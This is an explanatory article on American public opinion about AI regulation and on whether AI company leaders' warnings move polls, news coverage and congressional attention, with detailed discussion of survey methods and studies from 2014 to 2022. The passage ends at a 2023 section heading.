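# Public opinion on AI regulation and the political effect of technology leaders' warnings

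## How opinion and political attention are measured

AI regulation means binding government rules on how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. In surveys, large majorities of Americans favour such rules. The heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have repeatedly warned in public that the technology could do great harm. Their warnings mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

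Technology leaders' warnings can affect public opinion and law through several steps, any of which can fail. A warning may not increase news coverage, and coverage may not change what the public thinks. Lawmakers may respond to the coverage, the public, the warning itself or something else, such as an accident. Researchers therefore need different evidence for each step: article counts for news coverage, surveys for public opinion, and speeches, hearings, bills and votes for the policy agenda, meaning the issues on which lawmakers are spending time.

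### Support, salience and votes

Support is the share of survey respondents who favour a policy. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their view of it. Vote choice is separate from both, because a person can favour a policy, think it important, and still vote for a candidate who opposes it.

Pollsters usually measure an issue's salience by asking people to choose the most important one. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a randomly ordered list, and then the second biggest. Gallup's long-running question asks people to name the most important problem in their own words. Results from the two formats are not directly comparable, because people cannot pick an issue that is missing from a list, and an open question favours whatever they have just seen in the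 news.

Support and salience can differ widely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves roughly 2% who thought it was likely and did rank AI as one. "Don't care" is probably too strong, because someone who takes the danger seriously could still choose the cost of living and health care when limited to two issues.

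A popular policy can have little political force if few of its supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 75% of voters favour a law requiring safety tests for AI, 15% oppose it and 10% have no view. Only 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the law, but 10% of the opponents would, because they expect it to cost them money. In both cases, that is 1.5% of all voters. A legislator who considers only votes then has no reason to prefer either side, so a little lobbying by the opponents is enough to make the legislator oppose the law.

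There is evidence that people often do not vote according to the opinions they give pollsters. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. The exceptions are "issue publics", small and mostly separate groups with strong opinions about one narrow subject.

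Low salience in current polls does not prove that politicians can safely ignore an issue. Zaller gives the example of John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out of office if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters cared that much, but Kennedy acted as though they did, and Zaller thinks he may have been right.

### Who answers a poll

To build a probability sample, a pollster randomly draws names or households from a list that covers nearly everyone, usually a list of postal addresses. Every adult then has a known chance of selection. A probability panel is a group of people recruited in this way whom the pollster surveys repeatedly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, use a panel called AmeriSpeak for their joint polls. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults in June 2026. The Annenberg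 Public Policy Center (2026) also used a probability panel for its survey of attitudes to AI that spring.

An opt-in web sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. It is cheap and fast. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a much-used source of figures on AI regulation, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in two days. Some firms mix the methods. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight drew on people it had recruited through random addresses, random text messages and targeted online advertising.

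People who join opt-in survey panels may differ from everyone else. They spend time online and may well use AI more. Pollsters try to correct for these differences by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If graduates make up half of a sample but 35% of the population, each graduate gets a weight of 0.7 and each non-graduate a weight of 1.3. In July 2026 AP-NORC (2026) weighted its results by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The AI Policy Institute used much the same variables, except region, and also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch respondents who click without reading.

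Weighting can only correct for the characteristics it uses. If opt-in respondents of a given age, education and party are more interested in technology than others who match them on all three, the weighted result will still be off, and no one can tell by how much from the poll alone. Probability panels have a milder version of the same problem, because many of the people they invite refuse.

Polls also differ in the population they are meant to represent. AP-NORC's figures describe all adults, while the AI Policy Institute's describe likely voters. That difference alone can produce a gap of several points between them.

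### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error describes how far a result might stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer. Pollsters quote the largest value, which occurs when p is one half. With the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or about ±3.1 percentage points.

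The institute reported ±4.2, which is wider than the ±3.1 for a simple random sample because the responses were weighted. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers, which increases random error. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sampling inflate a survey's variance over that of a simple random sample. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the implied design effect is (4.2/3.1)², or about 1.85 with unrounded figures. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample size of about 545, meaning the poll has about the same random error as a simple random sample of 545 people.

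The same arithmetic works for any poll that publishes a sample size and a margin. The Annenberg centre also publishes its design effect, 1.68, so its poll can be used to check the method. A simple margin for its 1,330 respondents would be ±2.7, and multiplying that by the square root of 1.68 gives the reported ±3.5. *AI Principles* (2026), a web-panel poll from February 2026, had almost exactly as many respondents as the AI Policy Institute's poll but a noticeably wider margin.

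| Poll (2026) | Population | Respondents | Reported margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Principles* | Likely voters | 1,004 | ±4.7 | 2.31 | 435 |
| AI Policy Institute | Likely voters | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 545 |
| Echelon Insights | Likely electorate | 1,012 | ±3.7 | 1.44 | 700 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adults | 1,330 | ±3.5 | 1.68 | 790 |
| Verasight | Adults | 1,690 | ±2.8 | 1.38 | 1,225 |
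| AP-NORC | Adults | 3,040 | ±2.8 | 2.48 | 1,225 |

Light weighting gives a poll a small design effect and a tight margin of error, but it may leave the estimate more biased, so it would be a mistake to rank the polls by the last column. The formula for the margin also assumes random selection, which opt-in samples lack. Their reported margins hold only if the weighted sample behaves as a random one would.

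Margins of error are larger for smaller groups. AP-NORC's was ±4.6 points for Republicans and ±6.5 for independents. Margins are also larger for changes between polls. If two separate polls each have a margin of ±4.2 points, the margin on the change between them is √(4.2² + 4.2²), or about ±5.9, so a four-point rise in support after a warning could easily be sampling error.

### How the question shapes the answer

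Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It inflates agreement in questions such as "Do you agree that the government should regulate AI?" Researchers can detect it by asking a random half of the sample about the opposite statement instead. If 70% of one half agree that the government should regulate AI, and 45% of the other half agree that it should leave AI alone, the total is 115%, which suggests that at least 15% of people would have agreed with both statements.

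A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, so they can't simply say "yes" to a proposal. The result depends on what the alternatives are. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the other option was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% did when the other option was data centres with safety rules. Each figure measures a preference between two packages rather than support for a ban on its own, so a news report that quotes either figure without the alternative is incomplete.

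Sponsors can also influence results. They choose a poll's topics, wording and headline findings, and a sponsor with a position on the policy has reasons to favor some choices over others. The AI Policy Institute designed and ran its own questionnaire. It publishes the wording of every question so that outsiders can judge it, and in 2023 it had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. This offers only limited reassurance about the institute's panels, because YouGov's own panel is opt-in and the repeat used the institute's wording, so any slant in the questions would have affected both polls.

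### Theories of attention and opinion

Agenda-setting is the process by which attention in one arena (news, public, legislature) raises attention in another. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the classic test of this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much emphasis news outlets gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Swedish debate on AI, reports that later researchers concluded that the news media strongly influence what people think about but have less influence on which arguments they accept.

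Matching rankings do not show whether the media led the public, since editors also follow their readers. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a later study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck that addressed this problem. It found that issues with heavy coverage in Sweden became more important to the public over time, while issues low on the media's agenda showed no such effect. This suggests a threshold for AI. A few days of articles about a warning may not raise the issue's salience, even if months of coverage would. Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar argued in 2008 that Americans had come to pick outlets that suited their existing interests, so no shared agenda was left to set.

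When attention rises, it tends to fall again. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem that the public has not yet noticed. A dramatic event then alarms the public and makes people very confident that a solution is near. In the third stage, people slowly realise what the solution would cost and how many people benefit from things as they are. Interest then fades as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, usually while another issue is arriving to replace it. In the last stage, the problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

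Downs thought that only some issues go through the cycle. These tend to harm a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to lack anything intrinsically exciting once the first shock is over. AI partly fits this pattern, since job losses might hit a minority while cheaper services benefit everyone else. But human extinction would harm everyone, and new products may keep AI exciting for longer than smog was.

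He also noted that the agencies and programmes created during the peak usually survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government reorganisation peaks during the period of greatest public concern or in the period right after. If AI follows the same pattern, the best chance to create new institutions is probably during a wave of alarm or soon after it.

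John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers an explanation of why public alarm so often passes without leading to a law. Kingdon separated three streams of activity: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists are working on, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money on joining the three while the window is open. On this view, a warning from a company head can help get a problem recognised, but a law still requires a written bill and enough votes to pass it.

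In hindsight, almost any law looks as if it passed through a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who support the multiple streams framework, report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the criticism that its users use the same terms with different definitions. A claim that a warning opened a window is more credible if researchers define in advance what an open window would look like, for instance a finished draft bill and a committee chair who wants to advance it.

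Zaller's theory describes how individuals form the opinions that polls record. His basic unit, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), is the "consideration", any reason that might lead a person to take one side of an issue. A teaching outline, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, describes how people take in and recall considerations. The more attention people pay to an issue, the more messages about it they receive. They resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The more recently they have thought of a consideration, the more easily it comes to mind. The theory's final axiom, as quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that people answer survey questions by "averaging across the considerations that are immediately salient or accessible ...".

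An elite cue is a signal from a prominent person or party that people use to form an opinion. In Zaller's model, these cues come mostly from party leaders. The head of an AI company does not obviously belong to either side, so most people would have no partisan reason to resist a warning from one. Such warnings should therefore be persuasive until the parties take opposing positions, and less so afterwards. The model also implies that people surveyed in the week of a much-publicised warning will have it in mind when they answer, and may answer differently two months later without any deep change in their views.

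Zaller now thinks his 1992 book overstated the power of elites, partly because politicians consider what the public will accept when they choose their positions. A cue that seems to shape public opinion may therefore be a response to it.

There is one more complication, which is that opinion responds to policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, pointed out that many survey questions are relative: they ask whether there should be more or less of something than there is now. The demand for more policy, R, equals the public's preferred level of policy, P∗, minus the current level, P. Changes obey the same rule:

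ΔR = ΔP∗ − ΔP

Suppose the public wants regulation at level 7 and the current level is 3. The demand for more regulation is then 4. If a new law raises the level to 5, the demand drops to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation is right. The public acts like a thermostat, signaling for change when regulation is not at the level it wants and stopping once it is.

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991, using surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. To measure R, Wlezien subtracted the share of people who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little". No survey asked for P∗, the amount of spending people wanted, so for defence Wlezien used a stand-in, the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it. Net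 support for more spending fell after Congress appropriated more and rose after it appropriated less, for defence and across a set of social programmes.

He expected this only where policy is clear and salient to the public, and AI rules may be neither. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner restrict the model further, to issues that divide the parties. Still, the equation shows why trends need to be read with caution. The share of people who want "more regulation" will rise whether a warning raises P∗ or a repeal of existing rules lowers P, and a poll with that wording cannot show which happened.

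### Finding the effect of a warning

The simplest method is to ask the same question before and after an event. The wording, population and type of sample must be identical, or an apparent change in opinion may come from the survey itself. Interviewing the same people twice helps a great deal because it removes differences between samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran a second wave of its AI survey in June and July, and most of the 1,320 respondents appear to have taken part in the spring wave as well. Even a perfect panel can only show that opinion changed between two dates, not which of the many events in between caused the change.

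Survey experiments address that problem directly. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see either a warning or nothing or a neutral text, then compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than the margin of error is an effect of the warning. The setting is artificial, though, because in ordinary life many people never see the warning, or see it next to a rebuttal. Respondents in the comparison group may have heard similar warnings for years, in which case the experiment measures the effect of one more reminder. The questions also usually come within minutes of the warning, so Zaller's point about accessible considerations applies fully.

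Experiments of this kind measure how warnings affect opinion. To measure the effect on newspapers and legislatures, researchers use event studies. They count articles, hearings or bills in the weeks around a warning, estimate from earlier weeks how many there would have been anyway, and treat the excess as the response. This works fairly well for news coverage, which responds within days. It works less well for bills, which can take months to draft. Many American state legislatures also begin their sessions in January, so a warning in November will appear to cause a surge in bills even if it had no effect. Comparing the count with the same weeks in other years, or with bills on an unrelated subject, removes some of this error.

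Vector autoregression is a statistical method for several series that may influence each other. Let y be the number of times that members of Congress mention AI in a week, and x the number of news articles about AI companies' warnings. The equation for y is

yₜ = a + b₁yₜ₋₁ + … + bₚyₜ₋ₚ + c₁xₜ₋₁ + … + cₚxₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

Here t is the week, p is the number of past weeks that the researcher includes, and e is whatever the equation fails to explain. A twin equation has x on the left, so that influence can run in both directions. The test that the economist Clive Granger devised is a test of whether all the c terms are zero. The researcher fits the equation without the x terms and then with them, and compares the sums of squared errors, S₀ and S₁, over T weeks:

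F = [(S₀ − S₁)/p] / [S₁/(T − 2p − 1)]

A large F-statistic means that past news coverage improves the forecast of congressional attention beyond what Congress's own past attention provides. Researchers then say that news coverage "Granger-causes" congressional attention.

The phrase overstates what the test shows, which is only that one series helps predict another. A falling barometer helps predict a storm but does not cause it. If some third event affects the press this week and Congress next week, the c terms will be large even though the press had no influence on Congress. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) fitted a model of this type, with two weekly lags, to AI messages from the public, the press and Congress. He warns against a causal reading of his simpler, two-series regressions because of this problem. The test can also miss real effects.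 The lagged terms do not capture a response within the same week, and when Congress mentions an issue only a few times a week, there may be too little data to detect an effect.

Third events, such as incidents and product releases, are the main difficulty with the whole subject because they prompt both warnings and, independently, news coverage and political action. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development followed in March 2023. A rise in articles or hearings that spring could be an effect of the letter or of ChatGPT, which millions of people had started to use. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research by Xian and others in which English-language news about this kind of AI came in spikes that matched technical breakthroughs and policy debates. That pattern would mislead researchers using an event study. The problem recurred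 in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A senator alarmed that month might have been reacting to what the company said or to the model itself.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by studying releases that came without a warning and warnings that came without a release, though there are few clean cases of either. They can also read the bills. The evidence of influence is much stronger than timing alone if a bill contains a measure that only the warning had proposed, or if its sponsor quotes the warning when introducing it. Researchers also need to check whether the warning or the political attention came first, because a chief executive may speak out in response to a hearing that a committee has already scheduled.

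## 2014 to 2022: the first warnings and the first surveys

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the most prominent business leader to warn about AI in the 2010s. In 2014 he likened AI developers to people who summon demons and think they can control them, and in 2015 he signed a letter about the risk of an AI arms race, according to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Musk had a stake in AI himself, since he had put money into OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Tesla was developing self-driving cars.

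### Musk's appeal to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk told governors at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI threatened the existence of civilisation in a way that car accidents and faulty drugs did not, and that rules written after the harm would come too late. According to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, his main argument was that a company that paused to check its systems would fall behind its rivals and anger its shareholders, so only a regulator could get every company to pause at once.

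AI took up a small part of the hour. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, and Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, pressed Musk for more specific guidance, the Associated Press reported. He replied that governments should first understand what AI researchers had already achieved. Some of the politicians present doubted that it was wise to regulate a technology still in development. In Kingdon's terms, Musk brought the governors a problem but no proposal, such as a draft bill, for addressing it.

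Musk was more specific about car sales. He met several governors privately, and at least three of those meetings covered state laws that stopped Tesla from selling directly to customers. WNCW cites the journalist Maureen Dowd, who had already written that some of his critics thought he cared more about his brand than about saving the world. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, also criticised Musk's remarks, according to Fortune (2017).

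Neither Congress nor any state had created the regulator Musk wanted by the end of 2022. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have loosened regulation of self-driving cars by exempting more vehicles from federal safety standards and stopping states from setting their own design rules. The Senate never passed it. That December, members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The bill resembled the first step Musk had described, but advisory committees are such a common starting point that this is weak evidence that he influenced it. It did not become law. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have made large companies check their automated decision systems for bias and other harms, also failed.

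The White House did more about AI than Congress did, but it did not address the danger Musk had described. Schiff lists the American AI Initiative of 2019 among policies that treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth. An executive order of December 2020 directed federal agencies to use AI in ways that maintained public trust and protected privacy and civil rights, but it applied only to the government's own systems.

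Musk told the governors that the danger seemed so "ethereal" that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street (International Business Times, 2017).

### What people knew and thought

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015. Seventy per cent had heard the term "artificial intelligence". Interviewers then defined the term as the ability of computers to think and make decisions much as humans do, and asked how much people had heard about recent developments. Only 12% had heard a lot, and 35% had heard nothing.

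When interviewers asked about a possible threat to the human race's existence, 44% were very or somewhat worried and 55% were not. Musk's warnings probably explain little of this worry. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 44% were worried, compared with 47% of those who had heard nothing. If news of the warnings had alarmed many people, those who followed the subject should have been more worried. The comparison is rough, because only about 120 respondents had heard a lot. They were also better educated than average, and graduates worried much less than people who had not gone beyond high school (28% against 54%), so the difference in education could hide some effect of the news.

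Pessimism about AI was also much older than Musk's warnings. Another firm, Cambridge Reports, had asked in 1987 whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 39% expected more harm. In 2015 the figure was 42%. The share expecting more good showed a larger change, falling from 20% to 11%.

In early 2023 the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated its questions and found that the share of people worried about AI's threat to human existence had risen to 55%. Opinions about AI's effect on jobs and the quality of life had barely changed, so fear of extinction had grown without people becoming more negative about AI in general. But the eight years between the polls included both most of Musk's warnings and the release of ChatGPT, so comparing the polls cannot separate their effects.

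European opinion looked more united, largely because of the question pollsters asked. In March 2017, the European Commission's Eurobarometer pollsters interviewed about 28,000 people face to face and asked whether they agreed that robots and AI "are technologies that require careful management". Across the EU, 88% agreed and 7% disagreed, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Fewer than half had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, so at least 38% of respondents must have agreed without having come across the subject in that time.

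The 88% does not measure support for regulation. The statement does not specify who should do the managing, so management by a company's own safety team would count. Hardly anyone favours careless management. The question also has an agree-or-disagree format, so acquiescence bias would push the figure up.

Zhang and Dafoe ran the first broad academic survey of American opinion on governing AI. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people online between 6 and 14 June 2018 and matched them down to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. The researchers published their plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for striking results. They repeated the Eurobarometer question about the need for careful management, and 82% agreed while 6% disagreed. A random third of the sample saw the statement about "AI", another third about "robots"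 and the rest about both, but the answers barely differed. No version said that AI did *not* need careful management, so the experiment could not detect a tendency to agree with any statement.

Americans were less decided about whether to develop AI at all, with 41% in support, 22% opposed, and the rest neutral or unsure. Before answering, each person had read a definition of AI and five examples of its uses, from a list that included translation, spam filters and the diagnosis of skin cancer. These examples probably made AI sound useful and fairly harmless. When the researchers asked instead about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. Some 34% expected such machines to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option worded to include possible extinction. The median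 respondent saw a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

Many Americans thus shared something like Musk's concern by 2018, but they did not treat it as urgent. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate a selection of 15 global risks, and harm from AI ranked among the least likely and least severe. They also asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage 13 problems with AI. Protecting data privacy came top, with 64% calling it very important. Preventing failures of critical AI systems came last at 53%, although the question described accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe think that people gave lower ratings to problems they considered unlikely. Even the lowest figure is a majority because respondents did not have to choose between problems and could call all of them very important.

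Only about a quarter of Americans had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with about four in ten for technology companies. Confidence in companies was lower when the question named a particular one, and it was lowest for Facebook. In another 2018 survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, half of Americans gave no answer or said they did not know when asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and used.

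People may not have had the same technology in mind when they answered questions about AI. Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents ten products, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which ones used AI. More than 60% picked virtual assistants and social robots, but only 36% picked Google Search and 28% picked film and book recommendations. When these respondents said AI needed careful management, most were presumably not thinking of the systems that already chose much of what they read and watched. Some may have rushed through the list, since only 62% of those asked about robotics said social robots used it.

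Other polls from the period gave quite different impressions of the public mood. A Northeastern University and Gallup survey published in 2018 found that 77% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on work and life over ten years, and 23% a negative one. Those two figures leave no room for neutral answers, which more than a quarter of Zhang and Dafoe's sample had chosen. Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 48% of 2,200 adults polled that September thought the benefits of wider AI use outweighed the drawbacks. Stevens Institute of Technology, which sponsored the poll, said in the headline of its press release, *New Survey* (2021), that Americans "believe its benefits outweigh its risks", although slightly fewer than half had said so.

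### An early test of a warning from Musk

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether a warning could change opinions. All respondents read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A random quarter then read that the race could lead to catastrophic accidents, followed by a quotation from Musk, who called competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war. Another quarter read the same passage with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned of the dangers but added that AI could do good if people managed it well. A control group read nothing further.

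In the control group, 49% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and 14% disagreed. Among those who read Musk's warning, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed. The fall in agreement is well within the margin of error for groups of about 500, but the rise in disagreement is slightly outside it. Hawking's version had no detectable effect. Both versions contained the same passage about accidents, so the difference could come from Musk's name, from his mention of world war, or from chance. At most, Musk's warning changed the answers of a few people who had just read it, and the question was about military spending, not regulation.

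### What the news covered

Outside such experiments, people encountered warnings in the news, which gave far more space to companies' announcements. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed British coverage of AI in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's director, Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the distinct sources journalists used came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

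Studies elsewhere had similar findings. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers and broadcasters treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted few critics. Bruinsma and colleagues cite that research's explanation that Canada had made its AI industry a national project and journalists were reluctant to cover controversies about it. A review of 30 studies, which Nielsen also cites, found that coverage had grown strongly and was largely positive.

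Positive coverage of AI could still mention risks. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen of mostly American news between 2010 and 2022, in which 47% of articles about AI explicitly discussed some risk. The share had fallen by the end of the period. Nguyen's four categories of risk were cybercrime, false information, surveillance and biased data, so the 47% figure doesn't measure how often the press discussed the threat to human existence.

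Journalists relied on industry sources, but warnings still reached the news because Musk was an industry source himself. That reliance may have helped him, because journalists who already turned to company heads for AI stories would naturally report what one of them told governors. But these studies counted topics and sources over months or years, so they can't show how much coverage a single warning produced or how long that coverage lasted.

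### Whether Congress followed the public

The best evidence from this period on how the public, the press and Congress affected each other comes from Schiff, whose study covers January 2017 to December 2019. He measured public attention with 4,895,518 tweets that used the hashtag #AI, press attention with 5,773 *New York Times* articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence", and congressional attention with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets in those three years, so only roughly one in 750 was about AI, and more than half of the members who tweeted never mentioned it.

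Schiff then used lists of keywords to sort the texts into three frames, or ways of presenting an issue that stress one side of it. Words such as "startup" and "growth" marked the innovation frame, "privacy" and "bias" the ethics frame, and "China" and "arms race" the competition frame. A text could belong to several frames or to none. He checked the method by reading 2,000 tweets himself. It worked well overall but missed 30% of the public's tweets about ethics. He did not check the newspaper articles. A single keyword was enough to place an article in a frame, and the innovation list included forms of "change" and "billion", so about 90% of the articles fell into the innovation frame.

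The share of Congress's AI tweets that raised ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the share of the public's tweets that did so rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress evidently did not get their interest in ethics from people who used the hashtag.

To test for influence week by week, Schiff used ARIMA models (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average), which describe a series partly through its own past. Each model has three settings. The first, p, is how many past values it includes, and the last, q, is how many of its own past errors. The middle one, d, is how many times the researcher replaces each week's value with the change from the week before. This step matters because any two series that both grow over three years will look related, even if neither affects the other. For the link between the public and Congress,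 Schiff chose p = 0, d = 1 and q = 1. In simplified form, the model is

Δyₜ = βΔxₜ + eₜ + θeₜ₋₁

Here y is the number of AI tweets from Congress in week t, x is the number from the public, and Δ means the change since the previous week. The unexplained part is e, and θ lets some of one week's e carry over into the next. The main interest is in β, the change in Congress's tweets that goes with a change in the public's.

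The table gives Schiff's main results for a rise of one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical departure from the average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two series were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Rise in attention from | Predicted change for | Subject | Extra items a week | Change from average | p-value |
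|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | All AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Public | Congress | Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Public | Congress | Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Public | Congress | Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |
| *New York Times* | Congress | All AI | 0.87 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| Congress | *New York Times* | All AI | 1.57 | 8.5% | 0.010 |
| Congress | Public | All AI | 753 | 2.4% | 0.002 |
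| *New York Times* | Public | All AI | −30 | −0.1% | 0.896 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI, but only for AI in general and for its economic side. Newspaper coverage was also linked to congressional attention, though less strongly, and had no visible link to how much the public tweeted.

The percentages may be somewhat too high. Schiff compares the 1.49 extra tweets with an average of 6.66 a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years come to about 9.5 a week. Using the higher average, the increase would be about 16%.

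The word "lead" is a bigger problem, because x and y in the model refer to the same week, so β cannot show who moved first. When Schiff used only the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. He points out that the public's apparent effect on Congress is much larger than the reverse, 22% against 2%, and thinks this makes a shared outside cause less likely. But a correlation within one week is the same in both directions, and the nearly equal p-values (0.003 and 0.002) are consistent with this. Much of the gap probably arises because Congress's weekly count, only a handful of tweets, varied far more relative to its average than the public's count of 31,000.

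Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, does use earlier weeks. His version has three equations, one each for the attention of Congress, the public and the *New York Times*, and each equation includes the previous two weeks of all three series. Schiff used them to simulate a sudden rise in public attention and track its effects week by week. Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation also rose, but its attention to ethics and competition did not clearly rise. Public attention explained 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, and newspaper coverage explained 4 to 5%. Other groups explained only 1 to 2% of the variation in the public's or the newspaper's attention.

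These results support Schiff's conclusion better than the first set, but they do not establish the order of events either. To isolate a rise in one series, this version of the method must divide up the movements that the series share within a week. It assumes an order and attributes the shared movement to whichever series comes first. Schiff's own timing tests also suggested that the same week mattered more than earlier ones. An event that made the public and Congress tweet about AI within days of each other would produce much the same pattern.

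The finding on ethics is also less firm than it sounds, because Schiff failed to find an effect but did not show that there was none. The estimate is positive, at 0.26 extra tweets, compared with 0.46 for innovation. The p-values imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 for each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Missing 30% of the public's ethics tweets would also have weakened any measured link. The case against public influence is stronger for competition with China, where the estimate is close to zero.

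Earlier research on Congress as a whole had found less public influence. *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá et al., 2019) applied vector autoregression to tweets by legislators and citizens on 100 topics during the 2013–14 Congress. According to Schiff, it found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, while more attentive groups, including a party's own supporters, had a modest influence. Schiff presents his result as partly contradicting this one. The two may actually agree, because people who tweet with #AI are an attentive group and not typical of the general public.

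Twitter users in general were younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than other Americans. About 19% of the tweets with the hashtag used the innovation frame and only 5% used the ethics frame, which included privacy, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's respondents in 2018 ranked data privacy first. Some of the accounts probably belonged to companies, consultants and automated programs. Schiff argues that Twitter users like these are politically relevant because they resemble the people who vote and contact their representatives. His argument is reasonable, but it means his results describe the influence of people already interested in AI and give little evidence of what the majorities in opinion polls could achieve.

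Tweets are also a weak measure of what Congress does. Schiff cites research showing that politicians' priorities on Twitter match those in their press releases and parliamentary work, but a member can post about AI without ever drafting a bill. The models had no term for warnings, so they cannot isolate the effect of Musk's speech to the governors. Tweets that repeated it would mostly have counted as ethics, because the word list for ethics included "safe", "threat", "fear" and "humanity". Schiff found no reliable link between public and congressional attention to ethics.

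## 2023: the extinction warnings and the response in three jurisdictions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, technology leaders issued three prominent warnings. Some people were involved in more than one warning, but the requests in each were very different.

### A letter, a hearing and one sentence

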